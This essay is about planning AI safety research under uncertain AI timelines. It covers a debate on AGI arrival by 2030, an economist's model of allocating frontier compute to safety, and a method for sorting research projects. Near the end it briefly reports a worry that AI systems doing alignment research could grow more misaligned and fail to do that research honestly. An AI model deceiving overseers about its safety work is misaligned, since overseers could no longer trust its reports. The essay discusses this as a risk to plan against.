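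Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should hedge much more against early arrival. He is less sure about people who already work on AI risk. They hedge strongly, and some may even have bet on early arrival, though he admits it is hard to know everything the field is doing.

He also argues that work on AI safety and governance is worth more now because few people are doing it, and in some cases he considers this more important than the chance of finishing too late. But this is a reason to start useful work soon, whatever the arrival date, and not specifically a reason to plan for 2027. It favors starting a five-year research program today over spending five years on training before contributing anything.

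### What long projects can achieve

Ord's list of long-term work includes founding a research field or an organization, building a movement, doing foundational research, writing a book, completing a doctorate, training students and rising to a senior position in government. Much of this work grows as other people join it. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to good causes, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe told Ord he wanted to found a field called AI governance, Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their help.

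Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risks, because he thought AGI might be too close. People who now work on those risks often tell him that the book inspired them.

These cases show that slow projects can have very large payoffs, but not how often they do. Ord chose successes from his own experience, and most new organizations and books have far less influence. A researcher estimating the payoff of a new field should include the chance that nobody joins it.

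Long projects also have to suit a world that may be very different from today's. Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, many of today's companies, officials and technologies will still be in place. By 2035, other companies could be leading after a market crash, and American export controls might have backfired by giving China 13 years to build its own chip industry. Large language models did not exist nine years ago, so a technical agenda that depends on details of today's models is a poor way to prepare for late arrival, even if it would take ten years to complete.

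### Whether the field prepares too much for the next ten years

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that people who work on existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Benson-Tilsen tried to show that AGI was far from certain to come that soon.

Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet, and that resources alone won't supply them. He saw no strong evidence that language models already contained most of the necessary ideas. In his view, they had improved rapidly by absorbing human writing, which developers already had full access to. He compared extrapolating that improvement to watching the number of horses on a carriage double and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper.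 People did build much more powerful vehicles, but they needed new technologies.

He also doubted that automation would help much, because engineers with ten times as much free time don't have ten times as many deep ideas, and most people never have one. He put the chance that the AI companies' current kind of work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%. He thought even a forecast of 10% would probably lead people to choose the wrong projects.

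Demski began with a chance of about 50–60% by 2030. He gave several reasons:

- Companies had changed their methods when simple scaling reached its limits, with chat training in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024.
- Language models could learn from much less text. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers reached roughly GPT-2's level with about as much language as a person encounters.
- Capability researchers can try again after a failure, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence before they start.
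- AI could speed up research without being very creative. If it could turn every published idea into working code, a design that had needed 30 years of graduate students' work might take a few weeks to test.

By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He had worked out that AI would need to become a capable research assistant after only one or two more major changes in training, or through scaling alone before the money for it ran out around 2028.

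Events since then support Demski on how useful AI would be. In 2025 he complained that models' proofs of new theorems contained basic logical errors, and AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled also fits his argument about research assistants. But Benson-Tilsen predicted that language models probably wouldn't invent many important mathematical concepts or do insightful science by themselves within a few years, and he said explicitly that he wasn't predicting how fast companies could do their existing work. Solving a stated problem isn't quite the same as inventing concepts or doing insightful science, so the evidence against him is weaker than it first appears.

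The conclusion about projects doesn't depend on how the argument is settled. At Demski's 30%, a project that matures in 2030 keeps 70% of its value, and even at 50% it keeps half. Demski also expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to fall sharply after 2030 if it hadn't arrived, because spending on computing power couldn't keep growing so fast and the delay would be evidence against current methods. If that chance fell to 2%, a project that matures in 2035 would keep 63% of its value, seven points less than one that matures in 2030. Under this kind of forecast, a researcher who has already accepted a five-year project loses little by choosing a ten-year one.

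### Gan's model of when to spend on safety

The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines timing over a much shorter period. An AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The danger at each moment is

hazard = (danger per month + danger per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. If H is the total hazard over the period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

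The main scenario lasts 18 months, from the automation of coding to AI that beats top experts. Capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety 5% and customers 45%. Gan takes a 75% probability of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which makes H 1.39. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development. With these numbers, a discovery that halves the hazard would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 50% if it came at the start, to 58% if it came halfway, and not at all if it came after the 18 months.

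Shifting computing power to safety early also takes less from customers, because the company has less computing power at the start and its models are weaker. Gan lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received. With a constant share for safety, that loss allows a share of 14.8%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, for the same total loss, lowers the probability to 51%. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of the computing power on safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point.

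#### What Gan leaves uncertain

To study uncertainty, Gan models safety research in 13 ways. These differ, for example, in how productive the research is, whether its results still apply to stronger models and whether it also improves capability. A regulator must set the shares before learning which version is true.

In the ten versions where safety research doesn't improve capability, the fixed choice is within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant share Gan tested, chosen with full knowledge. When safety research does improve capability, not knowing this in advance can make the result 5.9 points worse in the main case. A field could therefore gain more from finding out which safety work speeds up AI than from predicting how productive safety research will be.

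The model starts once coding is automated, so this uncertainty doesn't include when AI will arrive. "Early" means the first months of an 18-month transition, and the model can't help a researcher choose between planning for 2027 and planning for 2045. Its percentages also depend on assumed hazards. Gan models one company, represents its rivals only as a limit on delay, and assumes that computing power grows at the same rate under every policy.

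The most important assumption for a research agenda is that AI makes capability research ten times faster over the 18 months but doesn't make safety research more productive. Gan calculates that shifting safety spending later, relative to spending on customers, could be worthwhile only if, as AI improved, safety research became more than about three times as productive. Even that might not be enough, because waiting leaves more of the danger in place.

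### Leaving the work to AI

OpenAI aims to build, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in January 2027 would finish almost four years after that target date. If AI could do the same research in a week, finishing it earlier would help little.

A researcher can allow for this by multiplying a project's value by the chance that AI would not otherwise do the work in time. In the November column of the table, the short projects are worth 1.6 and the long one 1.1. If AI has an 80% chance of doing the short projects in time but only a 10% chance of doing the long one, their values become 0.3 and 1.0. The prospect of automation can therefore favor the slower project if it produces something AI can't easily replace, such as a network of people whom governments trust.

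The evidence from 2026 is mainly about AI research in general. METR's assessment covers only well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can produce reliable safety research. Much of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. Gan's paper is a small example. Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, while Gan directed the work and checked the output.

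Demski explained that safety research may be harder to automate because safety researchers often have no good way to evaluate their ideas, while capability researchers can try theirs and see whether they work. AI trained on checkable problems may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, which is close to what Gan assumes. Mowshowitz also worries that if AI does all of the research, its successors will probably become more misaligned with each cycle of development. This is only a prediction, but it points to a circular problem, since anyone who leaves alignment research to AI needs to know that the AI is already aligned well enough to do it honestly.

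Researchers can reasonably leave large, easily checked jobs to AI, such as running many variations of an experiment. They should do other work beforehand:

- Develop ways to tell whether an AI's safety research is correct. These have to be ready before anyone relies on it, which could mean by March 2028.
- Start anything that takes calendar time, such as training people or building trust with officials.
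- Decide which questions AI should work on, since METR found that people still contribute the most important ideas.
- Secure computing power. Once AI does the research, a shortage of chips could limit safety work more than a shortage of people.

Safety research may not automatically get those chips. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week of 2026, and Gan says this estimate came from best-effort labels. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 requires them to monitor their models but doesn't reserve computing power for safety research.

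### Sorting an agenda

A research group can sort its projects in five steps.

1. *Date the first use.* Write down when somebody outside the project could act on the result, including the time for publication, training or persuasion.
2. *Estimate the payoff twice.* Suppose first that transformative AI arrives in two years, then that it takes more than ten. In the late case, assume different companies, officials and AI methods.
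3. *Subtract what AI will do anyway.* Reduce each payoff by the chance that AI would produce the same result in time and that people could check it.
4. *Put the project in a group.* Compare the two payoffs with what the same people could achieve on other work.

| Pays off | Typical projects |
| --- | --- |
| Only if arrival is early | Emergency plans for a pause within months; safeguards specific to current models; advice to officials who will soon leave office |
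| Only if arrival is late | A new academic field; a long career in government; theory that needs a decade before anyone can apply it |
| Either way | Methods for checking AI's research; tests of which safety work also speeds up capability; short training programs for new researchers |

5. *Fill the either-way group first, then divide the remaining people.* Use probability and importance for the division, as in the example of 100 researchers, and let individual skills decide who does what.

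Some late projects can move into the either-way group if they deliver part of their value early. Suppose the five-year project in the table produced 30% of its payoff after one year, perhaps by publishing its first results instead of saving everything for a book. On the November forecast, its value would rise from 1.1 to 1.9, which is more than the 1.6 for five short projects.

The group should repeat the exercise when the forecasts move earlier or later. If an automated AI researcher appears, projects that need several more years lose much of their value. If 2030 passes without one and spending on computing power slows, Demski's reasoning implies a lower chance of arrival in each following year, and more people should move to long projects.
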